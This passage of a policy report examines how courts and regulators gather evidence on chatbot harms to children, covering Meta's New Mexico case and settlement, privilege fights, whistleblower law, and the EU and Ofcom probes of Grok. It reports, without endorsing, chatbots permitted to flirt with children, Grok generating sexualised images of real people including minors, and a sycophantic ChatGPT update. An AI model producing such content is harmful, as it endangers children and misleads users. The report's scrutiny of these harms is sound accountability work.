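Meta could supply nearly all of this without publishing any dangerous prompts. Its Muse Spark report already explains in general terms how the company grades answers.

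### The verdict and the judge's order

The jury trial ended on 24 March 2026. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million, according to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in the state had used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or would not have used them had they known. The verdict was therefore about what Meta had told users of its social networks, and it does not show what weight, if any, the jurors gave to the chatbot tests.

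Judge Biedscheid then heard three weeks of evidence in May without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning in law that they unreasonably interfere with a right shared by the whole community. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for reducing the harm, including $420 million for treatment.

His judgment does not cite the three failure rates. Its factual finding on chatbots is one short paragraph that relies on another witness, Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation. Levine testified that both adults and adolescents could misuse the chatbots to create sexualised interactions. The red-team figures made headlines in February, but the order Meta must obey does not visibly reflect them.

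That order has two rules on chatbots. Meta must prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. It must also prevent adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with someone under 18. The second rule resembles what Sinha and Davis argued for in early 2024.

The judge set no test for either rule. He specified no prompts, acceptable failure rate or target prevalence. His order is more exact about detecting new child sexual abuse material. Within 30 days, Meta must report its current detection rate, and it must improve that rate by at least 5% by the end of the order. He could have similarly required Meta to test its chatbots by running a fixed set of prompts on a teenager's account every six months and reporting the results.

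The order is also limited to New Mexico, and ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) notes that Meta may have to identify the state's users by their internet addresses. The judge excluded WhatsApp, reasoning that the app does not recommend strangers or harmful posts to teenagers. That reasoning makes sense for messages between people, but Meta's AI assistant is also available inside WhatsApp, so the order as written seems to leave teenagers in New Mexico without the chatbot protections there.

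### Why there will be no monitor

Meta must report on its compliance with each measure by 30 June and 31 December every year for five years, and it must file the reports in the court case so that the public can read them. This could be a real change, because Meta publishes no failure rates for its teenage chatbot experience. Whether it is will depend on how much detail Meta includes, since the judge asked only for the "status and progress" of its compliance.

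The state asked for an independent child safety monitor to supervise Meta's compliance on the court's behalf. A Meta compliance executive testified on 15 May that a monitor would only slow down the development of new safety features, according to *Meta Safety Monitor Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told* (Salvatore, 2026).

The judge refused the request, but for a different reason. He found the state's account of what the monitor would examine, and by what standards, "extremely vague" and often aspirational. He used a comparison Meta's lawyers had introduced between its platforms and a polluting factory. A factory monitor measures known pollutants and reports whether they are at satisfactory levels. New Mexico's monitor, he wrote, would have chosen the pollutants, decided what level of each was acceptable, and perhaps made the factory make a different product. He also doubted that one monitor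 could be useful on matters as varied as age checks, police training and school materials.

The judge tried instead to write requirements objective enough that the state could enforce them by returning to court. New Mexico's Department of Justice may delegate compliance checks to other agencies or bring in outside experts. If the two sides keep disputing a particular requirement, the judge may still appoint a monitor for it.

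The judge's criticism of the state's plan is persuasive, but it also applies to his own rules on chatbots. They ban sexualised conversation with minors but do not provide for anyone to measure it. Brooke Istook of the Heat Initiative, a child safety group, welcomed the court's involvement because someone official would now be "checking the homework of these companies". For chatbots, the court will have Meta's own reports, plus whatever the state can find by testing the product from outside or by asking the judge for more.

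An appeal could also delay the reports, which are due only during the five-year period. That period stops running during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, a financial guarantee that it can pay if it loses. Meta has said it will appeal, according to ABC News, and in a statement on the day of the ruling it said it was confident in its record of protecting teenagers. The order sets no general deadline for introducing the new safeguards.

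### The settlement with 51 attorneys general

Meta faced a second trial that summer, in a federal court in Oakland, California, where a coalition of states accused it of designing its platforms to keep children hooked. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and on 26 August Meta and 51 attorneys general announced a settlement, subject to the court's approval. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) puts the payment at up to $17 billion over ten years. New Jersey's attorney general gave a range of $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

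Most of the terms concern the time teenagers spend on the apps. They include a default two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and no notifications during school hours. None of the terms in California's announcement is about chatbots. Meta (2026) also highlighted time limits, night-time blocks and parental controls, and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures.

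Torrez, whose state was not part of the deal, had hoped it would include New Mexico's "direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors", he said in an interview for *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026). He still called the settlement real progress. Phillip Yannella, a privacy lawyer whom Gioino also interviewed, defended the settlement, saying that child safety advocates could always ask for more but that these protections had not existed the day before.

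The other states secured the auditing that New Mexico had failed to get. Meta must take on an independent auditor for five years, with "expansive access to information and resources". The auditor will report regularly and may take concerns directly to the attorneys general. California's announcement does not specify whether the reports will be public. It is also unclear how far the auditor can investigate chatbots, since the published terms contain no chatbot rule. The terms do ban false or misleading statements about safety features, so if Meta advertised a protection for teenagers who use its AI characters, an auditor might reasonably ask to see the tests behind the claim.

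According to PPC Land, the settlement preserves claims from state investigations into Meta products or practices that Colorado's attorney general listed in a letter of 25 August. The parties did not attach the letter to the judgment, so outsiders cannot tell whether chatbots are on the list. Fortune (2026) reported just before the Oakland trial that Torrez was already working with New Mexico legislators on two bills that would extend child safety rules to AI and chatbots.

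## Leaked chatbot rules and whistleblowers at Meta

The meaning of a chatbot's failure rate depends on what the company's rules allow. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of Meta's rules from a leaked internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to decide which answers were acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots.

### What the rules permitted

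Under the rules, it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. The chatbot was not allowed to describe sexual actions to a child during role-play, but it was allowed to call an eight-year-old "a work of art", an example The Decoder (2025) took from the Reuters story. Global News, which republished the story, reports that the rules also allowed a chatbot to make false medical claims or help someone argue that Black people are "dumber than white people".

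Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, which Meta confirmed was genuine. The company removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children only after Reuters asked about them. In a letter to the company, Senator Edward Markey noted that Meta had called their inclusion an error, but he still found it "inexplicable". Someone had written worked examples for these conversations, so the passages are unlikely to have been accidental, though an approver could well have missed a line in 200 pages.

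Rules like these also determine which replies count as failures in a test. Suppose testers posing as children send a chatbot 1,000 messages, and it flirts in 300 replies but never describes a sexual act. Under Meta's old rules on romance, its failure rate would be 0%. An auditor therefore needs the rules that were in force on the day of the test. The software developer Simon Willison called such documents some of the best available guides to how these systems can be expected to behave, and wished that AI companies would publish more of them (Willison, 2025). However, they record what a company intended and cannot show how often its chatbots flirted with real children.

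### What Hawley and the states asked for

Josh Hawley, chairman of the Senate subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, wrote to Zuckerberg on 15 August 2025. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, he asked for every draft and version of the rules by 19 September. He also asked for red-team reports, incident logs, anything prepared for senior leaders about the risks to minors, and documents showing who decided to revise the rules, when and why. He told Meta to preserve all of this immediately, including material on personal devices that employees used for work.

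Whatever Meta sent the chairman does not appear to be public. A chairman's letter is a request, and Congress needs a subpoena to compel an answer. Four weeks later, the FTC ordered Meta to provide much of the same material, with legal penalties for not complying.

The Texas attorney general announced an investigation of Meta AI Studio and Character.AI on 18 August on a different theory, alleging that the companies were misleading consumers into thinking their chatbots were mental health tools (Capriel (2025), in *Texas Investigates Meta Over AI Mental Health Services*). No records from that investigation seem to have come out either. The internal chatbot records that became public came from New Mexico's lawsuit. More states may now try, since Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said in August 2026 that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" to social media (Whitford and Miller (2026),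 in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

### What the researchers said about the lawyers

Jason Sattizahn worked at Meta from 2018 to April 2024 and was a safety researcher in its virtual reality division when he left. He told Congress in 2025 that Meta had introduced processes to "manipulate, control, and erase data". In New Mexico he testified that a company lawyer was present "at every single stage of research" and had the final word on it. He told a Tennessee jury in August 2026 that during a trip to Germany, Meta had asked him to delete survey data about child sexual exploitation. MLex (2026) reports that he then began downloading documents in his hotel room to give to Congress.

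Other employees had complained in writing. In July 2023 Instagram's teen well-being team was preparing slides for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, when at least six company lawyers began editing them. The lawyers removed figures showing that teenagers saw eating-disorder content at 2.5 times the adult rate, and content about bullying, suicide, hate and nudity at 1.5 times. Where the slides said teenagers and parents were "worried" about social media, the lawyers changed the text to say that teenagers and parents "care deeply" about it. Meagan Palatino, a member of the team, guessed in a group chat that the lawyers "don't want a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify.

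Meta denies suppressing research and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget, *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*). Mosseri testified that he had never encouraged people to bring him less information. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, had asked in the chat whether the legal team wanted the slides shared "at all". He testified that his team had moved the deleted material to later slides, and that the meeting led to Instagram's Teen Accounts, a set of protections launched in 2024 (MLex, 2026).

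The chat is better evidence than Sattizahn's general claims because it shows particular edits as they happened. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland, would not let him make sweeping statements about Meta's policies, noting that he was not a senior employee. None of this research was about chatbots, but a company could put its chatbot tests through the same legal review.

### How legal privilege works

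Suppose a researcher at Lark, the invented company, finds that an affectionate persona keeps 14-year-olds chatting past midnight. She emails Lark's lawyer to ask whether this breaks the law. Her question and his answer are privileged if she wrote in confidence to get legal advice and he replied as a lawyer. The privilege belongs to Lark, so she cannot waive it.

If a state later sues and demands the file, Lark can withhold the emails, but it must list them in a log and prove that they are privileged. The state can challenge the claim, and a judge may then read the emails privately. If Lark hands them over by mistake, it can try to get them back. It can lose the privilege by revealing the advice to outsiders.

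The finding about 14-year-olds is not privileged, because privilege covers communications, not the facts discussed in them. Judge Gonzalez Rogers gave her own hypothetical example, reported in Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026), in which a lawyer privately tells a researcher to change report A and the company publishes the result as A1. The instruction may stay secret, but the researcher can testify about what was in A.

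Sending research through a lawyer therefore protects it only when the main purpose is legal. If Lark's lawyers ask for an analysis to help them advise on a lawsuit, Lark has a good claim to keep it confidential. If engineers would have run the same red-team test anyway, copying in a lawyer should not make it confidential. Gonzalez Rogers regarded a lawyer's comments on ongoing research as business advice, so Lark would have to disclose similar comments.

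Even genuine legal advice loses its protection when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. Courts in the District of Columbia extend this crime-fraud exception to other serious misconduct that undermines the legal process.

### The rulings on Meta's documents

The District of Columbia, which was also suing Meta, sought four documents in which researchers recounted lawyers' advice. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia granted the request on 23 October 2025. According to her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, lawyers had advised the researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of their work. Two of the documents concerned removing evidence that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it. Meta already faced related lawsuits at the time.

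Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability, and she applied the crime-fraud exception. She did not decide whether Meta had in fact done so.

Peter Kang, the federal magistrate judge handling discovery in California, read the same four documents and refused to apply the exception. He reasoned that advice to destroy evidence would not be privileged, but that Meta had kept the earlier versions of the research. He ordered Meta to produce those versions so that the plaintiffs could see each change, and he left the plaintiffs free to argue for the exception again if the versions turned out not to exist. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) goes through his reasoning document by document. A state judge in Los Angeles also rejected the exception.

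Business groups supported Meta when it asked the District's highest court to overturn Williams's orders. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) argues that almost any advice on reducing legal risk could be said to "obfuscate" liability, and that companies unsure of their privilege would stop speaking frankly to their lawyers. That is a serious objection to the breadth of Williams's reasoning. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court nevertheless refused Meta's request in July 2026, finding that the record did not "clearly and indisputably" rule out her conclusion. That standard is hard to meet, so the decision does not fully endorse her view.

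On 25 August 2026 Gonzalez Rogers overruled Kang and removed the redactions from the July 2023 chat, which appears to be one of the four documents. She relied on a simpler ground, that the lawyers had given business advice. That ground could matter more for chatbot records, since a regulator would not have to show any wrongdoing. But Meta settled the next day, and other courts do not have to follow her ruling.

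The states saw the full chat only in the middle of the trial. Lawyers who planned to seek sanctions said Meta had also taken more than 73,841 documents off its privilege logs and produced them months after fact discovery closed (Atkins (2026), in *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log*). A privilege claim can therefore keep a record from an opponent for most of a case, even if the claim eventually fails.

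### Why a company might prefer not to know

The states' case in Oakland relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, according to the privacy group EPIC. If Meta had studied teenagers less, the states would have had less to show the jury. A rule that forces companies to disclose evidence of harm could therefore lead them to test less or write less down.

Some of the caution is reasonable. The Chamber points out that lawyers routinely advise staff not to present a guess as the company's conclusion, and cites a guide called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. But the same advice might discourage an engineer from recording an early worry that turns out to be right.

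Lark can roughly estimate the risks and costs of testing and fixing its memory feature. The feature has a 50% chance of being dangerous for teenagers. If it is dangerous and Lark never tested it, Lark has a 20% chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit. A test would cost $1 million, and removing the danger would cost $30 million in lost revenue. If Lark finds the danger and launches without fixing it, the test report raises its chance of losing to 50% and the damages to $200 million.

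| Lark's choice | Expected cost with no duty to test | Expected cost with a duty to test |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the test | $10 million | $20 million |
| Test, and fix any danger | $16 million | $16 million |
| Test, and launch regardless | $51 million | $51 million |

With no duty to test, Lark saves $6 million by staying ignorant. The last column adds a $50 million penalty for skipping the test and a 20% chance that the regulator notices. Testing is now cheaper. If the chance of being caught falls to 10%, skipping costs $15 million and Lark is better off ignorant again. (If the fix cost only $10 million, Lark would test without any duty at all.)

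Jurors in Oakland saw an internal Meta document containing the sentence "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine", Fortune (2026) reported. The document listed Fogu as lead author, but he said he did not remember writing it, and a single document does not establish a company policy.

A duty to test helps more than duties to keep records and penalties for losing them. US federal courts can penalise a party that fails to preserve electronic records for a lawsuit, but only if the records existed, so they cannot penalise a company under this rule for a test it never ran. Gonzalez Rogers warned that she might let jurors draw an unfavourable conclusion from Signal messages that Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer and a witness for the states, had deleted (Daily Journal's *Whistleblower can testify at social media addiction trial despite deleted Signal messages* (2026)).

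The three duties could remove most of what companies gain from ignorance if the law also specified what to test and what to record. Otherwise Lark could comply by running 50 easy prompts and recording a one-line result. Someone also has to check compliance. Under Meta's settlement with the states, the company must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are "non-binding", Tech Policy Press notes.

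### Who protects the employee who speaks up

If a company skips a test or waters down a report, an employee may be the only person who can tell a regulator. US law protects that employee only in some situations.

The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars listed companies from retaliating against staff who report suspected fraud on shareholders. The Dodd-Frank Act also rewards tips that lead to large penalties from the Securities and Exchange Commission. A chatbot engineer could use these laws by arguing that the company had misled investors about safety, as Frances Haugen did after copying Facebook's internal research in 2021. Since 2008, federal law has also protected employees of toy makers and other manufacturers who report breaches of product safety rules, but it has had no equivalent protection for someone who warns the Federal Trade Commission that a chatbot is harming children.

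Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect AI workers who report breaches of federal law or substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It protects certain safety staff at developers of the largest models when they report breaches of the act or dangers arising from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a chatbot that harms teenagers one at a time would not qualify.

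An older section of California's Labor Code is more useful for consumer harms. It protects employees who tell a public agency or a manager about something they reasonably believe to be illegal. A false public claim about child safety could count. An employee who objected to the rule on "romantic or sensual" chats would have had to identify a law the rule broke. The section does not cover leaks to the press, so it would have offered little help to whoever gave Reuters the rules.

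## The European Commission's investigation of Grok on X

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) depends less on employees who speak up, because it requires the largest platforms to report their risks in writing to the European Commission. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating whether the social network X had done this for Grok, a chatbot from xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies. Much of the case depends on the risk assessment that X should have filed before releasing Grok's features to its users.

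### From the images to a formal case

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to alter photos of real people, including children, and it undressed them or put them in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample. A proper count should be possible from X's own logs.

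On 8 January 2026 the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data on Grok's features until the end of the year. The Commission said in a social media post that it had also sent X a detailed request for information and was reviewing the answers. The order came early enough to be useful, since within a few months nobody might have been able to reconstruct how Grok worked in December.

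In mid-January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The restriction applied to all users, "including paid subscribers", according to PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*.

The Commission then opened a formal investigation on 26 January. It wrote in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risks "seem to have materialised". It also extended its December 2023 investigation of X's recommender systems, which choose the posts each user sees, to cover the effects of basing them on Grok.

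More than ten months later, the Grok case was still open. The European Commission's list of its enforcement steps, updated on 6 November 2026, includes no finding, fine or commitment on Grok, and Vergnolle still described the case as pending on 3 December. The Commission did fine X €120 million in December 2025, but for other breaches, including a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to outside researchers' access to public data. The Commission accepted X's plan to correct those breaches in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The US government has since announced it will join Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

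Ten months is not unusually long. The Commission took almost 19 months to fine the shopping platform Temu and 28 months to fine its rival AliExpress. But the retention order expires on 31 December 2026, probably well before the case ends. The Commission's list records no extension, but it also omits the original order, so this is weak evidence that there has been none. If the Commission lets the order lapse, X will have one less reason to keep the records that show who approved Grok's image features.

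### The report due before launch

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the law calls very large online platforms or search engines. X reported 115.1 million. Under Article 34, such a service must assess its systemic risks every year and before it deploys any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. These risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to minors. Article 35 requires the service to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, and Article 42 requires it to send its reports to the Commission and later publish them.

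The Commission is examining whether X took these steps for Grok, and in particular whether X sent the Commission a separate report before deployment. X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentions Grok. A separate report could still exist in the Commission's confidential file, but a company that had carefully studied Grok would have had little reason to leave it out of every annual report.

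X might argue that Grok was never part of the service it had to assess. Article 34 covers a platform and its "related systems", but CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, points out that the law does not define that term. Under the DSA's recitals, which explain its purpose, platforms should focus on the systems that may contribute to the risks. Vergnolle studied the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a related system. Her reading is convincing for the Grok account that users can summon in a public post, since its pictures appeared in X's own feeds, but the separate Grok app is a harder case.

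X could also dispute that a particular feature was likely to have a critical impact. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that X had been adding Grok's functions to the platform since 2024, so there was no single launch to judge. X makes the first judgment about which of these additions needs a report, much as companies answering the FTC decide which updates are material. But apps that undress people in photos had been notorious for years, so it is hard to see how X could have judged the impact of a tool that edits photos of strangers on request to be minor.

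X's annual reports did cover child sexual abuse material in general. In one, X called it a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate. Platforms commonly rate the risk that remains after their safeguards, so the rating might have been defensible for a network where people could only upload pictures. X needed to reassess the risk once Grok could generate new pictures on the platform.

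### When the document is the breach

To see how these duties differ, suppose the invented company Lark offers its chatbot inside a platform with 60 million users in the EU, and on 1 March it adds a photo-editing tool.

| What Lark did | What the Commission would have to show | Likely breach |
|---|---|---|
| Filed no report | The tool was likely to have a critical impact, and no report arrived | Failure to assess and report |
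| Filed a thorough report on 20 March | The same likely impact, and a report dated after the launch | Late assessment |
| Filed two general pages about AI on 20 February | Lark ignored evidence about its own product | Inadequate assessment |
| Filed a report on 20 February that found a serious danger, then launched without filters | Reasonable measures were available | Failure to mitigate |
| Filed a thorough report and tested its filters, but some abusive images got through | The filters fell short of what was reasonable | Possibly none |

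The Commission could prove the first two breaches by comparing the launch date with the date on the report, without tracing any image or showing that it hurt anyone. A missing report is also easy to notice, so Lark would gain less by skipping the work than in the earlier calculation of its costs.

The Commission has already fined one company, Temu, for a poor assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online shopping, seriously underestimated how often customers would meet illegal products, and did not properly examine how the site's design could spread them. The Commission called the failure "particularly serious" even though Temu had filed a report on time.

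The Commission needed evidence from outside the report to show that it was wrong. It had an independent testing organisation buy products from Temu as an ordinary customer would. A very high percentage of the chargers selected failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could choke a child. The Commission also used customs data and Temu's answers to two requests for information. The equivalent for Grok would be to send it a fixed set of photo-editing requests and compare the failure rate with whatever X had predicted.

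Old reports can also become evidence of inaction. On 3 December 2026 the Commission made preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It noted that Meta had identified the risk, which stayed largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still contest the findings. Together, the two cases give companies a reason to write specific assessments and to fix the problems they describe, since a company can be fined for a vague report or for failing to act on an honest one.

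The rules are weaker against a company that writes a specific report and gets the risk wrong in good faith. The Commission would then have to argue about what X should have foreseen and which filters were reasonable. The evidence so far on the filters reflects poorly on X. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, far fewer than Character.AI reported to eSafety.

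### What the Commission can demand

An investigation usually begins with requests for information. The Commission can send a simple request, which a company may decline to answer, or a formal decision that requires an answer. It can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to either, and add periodic penalties if the company misses the deadline in a decision, as EU Reporter (2023) explains in its report on the first request to X.

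X knew that regulators were interested in generative AI well before the Grok images spread. In March 2024, about 21 months earlier, the Commission asked X and seven other large services how they were dealing with the technology's risks, according to Pinsent Masons' *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny*. The services had until 5 April to answer the questions on elections and until 26 April to answer the rest. X's answers are not public. The Commission's 2026 questions about Grok are not public either, although the FTC did publish its questions.

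The Commission can interview anyone who agrees to talk, including former employees. It cannot compel testimony in these interviews, so this power is weaker than the FTC's civil investigative demand. If a manager had overruled an engineer who refused to approve Grok's image tool, the engineer could volunteer an account, but the manager could decline to give one.

An inspection puts more pressure on the company. Commission officials can enter its premises, examine and copy records, and ask staff on the spot to explain a document. They can also bring outside experts and demand explanations of how the company's systems and algorithms work. But X has its EU headquarters in Ireland, while xAI developed Grok in the United States, so officials inspecting the Dublin office might find few of the people who chose Grok's settings.

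The Commission's monitoring powers also allow it to order a platform to provide access to its databases and algorithms and explain them, to appoint outside experts to help, and to order the platform to retain documents. In January 2025, the Commission used these powers in its older investigation of X, ordering the company to keep documents and asking for access to some of its technical interfaces. Similar access to Grok could let experts see the system prompt and filters that were live on a given day, and perhaps run test requests against an old version if X had kept one.

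While a case is open, the Commission can impose interim measures if X does not make significant changes, and it can accept commitments that X offers (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). Once the Commission formally opened the case, national regulators could no longer pursue the matter themselves, according to the copy of its announcement published by IT-Online. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, still takes part because X is based there, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*.

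If the evidence supports a breach, the Commission sends the company preliminary findings. The company can read the Commission's file and reply before any final decision. The fine can be up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The company may also have to submit a plan for fixing the breach, which Temu had three months to write.

The maximum fine for a bad answer is much lower, at 1% of turnover. If Lark has a turnover of €3 billion, it risks a fine of up to €180 million for failing to assess a danger, but only €30 million for hiding the test report that would prove that failure. Periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover narrow the gap. For Lark, the maximum is about €411,000 a day, or roughly €123 million after 300 days. But the Commission can insist on a missing report only if it has some reason to think the report exists, and that reason may well come from an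 employee.

### The yearly audit

Very large platforms must also hire an outside firm every year to audit whether they comply with the DSA. The platform chooses and pays the auditor. To limit the conflict of interest, the law bars firms that have recently sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit, and the fee cannot depend on the result. A firm may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

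The auditor can question the platform, ask for data and visit its premises. Its opinion must be positive if the platform complied and negative if it did not. A positive opinion can come with comments, which typically point to improvements the platform should make. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the auditor recommends specific changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it will not and what it will do instead. Both the audit and the platform's answer must eventually be public.

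X's first audit ended in August 2024, more than a year before the Grok images spread, so it could not have tested the features behind them. X's annual risk reports did not mention Grok, so a later auditor who relied on the company's description of its service could check every control in the reports without examining the chatbot. To catch the omission, the auditor would have had to list the platform's systems independently and ask why Grok was missing. Vergnolle wants the Commission to state clearly which systems count as related, so that platforms cannot leave out integrated services as they like.

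Timing limits even an audit with the right scope. If a platform releases a feature in December and its audit ends the following August, millions of people may use the feature for eight months before the auditor gives an opinion. The report due before launch is meant to cover that period.

### Chatbots with no platform around them

The Commission can investigate Grok because X is a very large platform. The same reasoning should apply to Meta AI inside Instagram and My AI inside Snapchat, since Instagram and Snapchat are also on the Commission's list of very large platforms. A chatbot with its own website or app has to qualify on its own.

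PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, based on OpenAI's own figure of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, and that the added duties will apply from the end of December 2026. These duties include protecting the privacy and security of minors, and breaches can bring fines of up to 6% of global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

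The search engine label is an odd fit for ChatGPT, which people also use for company and advice. It is not obvious how a law written for search results applies to a long private conversation in which ChatGPT looks nothing up. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) expects many such questions to be answered only as the Commission supervises the service. If the designation covers the whole product, OpenAI would have to assess any feature, such as memory, that was likely to have a critical impact on the risks before releasing it. It is unclear whether the 2025 update that made ChatGPT sycophantic would have met that threshold.

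No other stand-alone chatbot was on the Commission's list in November 2026, so the list left out the Grok app and every companion app eSafety questioned. The number of users is a sensible way to decide where a regulator should spend its time, but a poor measure of danger to an individual. Chub AI, which has no filters on its output, would face none of these duties unless it reached 45 million users in the EU.

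### The 2023 report that stayed secret

A platform must also publish its risk report within three months of the end of the audit, though it may redact confidential parts. The Commission received X's first report on 14 September 2023, but X did not publish a redacted version until 27 November 2024, the last permitted day. On the same timetable, the public would first see OpenAI's report on ChatGPT in about March 2028.

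A journalist tried to get X's report sooner. On 26 September 2023, twelve days after the Commission received it, he requested it under the EU law on public access to documents. The Commission refused in November and again in June 2024. He then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025) sets out the arguments.

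The Commission relied on a general presumption that documents in its investigation files are confidential, instead of going through the report line by line to decide what could be released. EU courts have accepted such a presumption for merger and state aid cases. The Commission argued that releasing the report would harm X's commercial interests and make platforms and informants less willing to cooperate. It later added that public reactions could interfere with the auditors' work. It wanted to keep the unredacted report confidential even after X had published its own version.

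Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, found this unreasonable. Companies in merger cases can expect their files to stay secret, but the DSA requires platforms to publish their risk reports whether or not they are under investigation, so the reports cannot consist entirely of trade secrets. She was also unconvinced by the concern about the auditors, because the Commission had itself published details of its case against X while the audit was still running.

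The Commission's concern about cooperation has some merit. A platform that expects its documents to reach the press may write them with its lawyers in mind, as happened with some of Meta's research slides. That concern could justify withholding particular passages, but the journalist never received a passage-by-passage explanation. He complained that X had blacked out key parts of the version it published.

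Anjinho recommended in November 2025 that the Commission assess the report individually, including the redacted parts, and release as much as it could. The Commission did not do so, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*. She closed the case on 7 May 2026 with a finding of maladministration. The finding is not legally binding, according to MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026). The journalist still has only X's redacted version.

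The Commission has meanwhile written the presumption of secrecy into its rules on access to documents. When Anjinho made her recommendation, two cases before the EU's General Court were challenging those rules. If the rules stand, anyone who asks the Commission whether X ever filed a report on Grok may get the same answer as the journalist. In Britain, someone asked Ofcom, the regulator, for X's response to its enquiries about Grok. Ofcom refused under an exemption that does not require it to weigh the public interest.

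### Ofcom's parallel case

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened its investigation a week later, two weeks before the Commission. It sent X legally binding information requests and, unlike the Commission, announced tests of its own. In February and March its researchers used Ofcom's own accounts and devices to study X and Grok, according to Digital Policy Alert. But Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate illegal images made in the stand-alone Grok app, because the Online Safety Act mostly covers material that users share with each other or find through search. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), it narrowed the case on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content, after X had closed gaps that let unverified accounts see pornography. It made no finding on the duties to children that it set aside. The maximum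 fine is higher than in the EU, at £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. To help establish what X knew, Ofcom could also appoint a skilled person or make X appoint one, and X would have to pay for the report and give the expert reasonable help. An expert in testing image generators could use that access to compare X's internal results with Grok's output, although Ofcom has not announced such an appointment in this case. Ofcom lacks a quick way to order changes while it investigates. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Ofcom's head of online safety suggests that Parliament consider giving it one for urgent cases (Griffiths, 2026).

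## The UK privacy regulator's review of Snapchat's My AI

An older British case is easier to follow than the one on Grok because the regulator finished it and published its reasons. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, examined the risk assessment for My AI, a Snapchat chatbot that Snap built with OpenAI's GPT technology. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) covers five versions that Snap wrote between February and November 2023.

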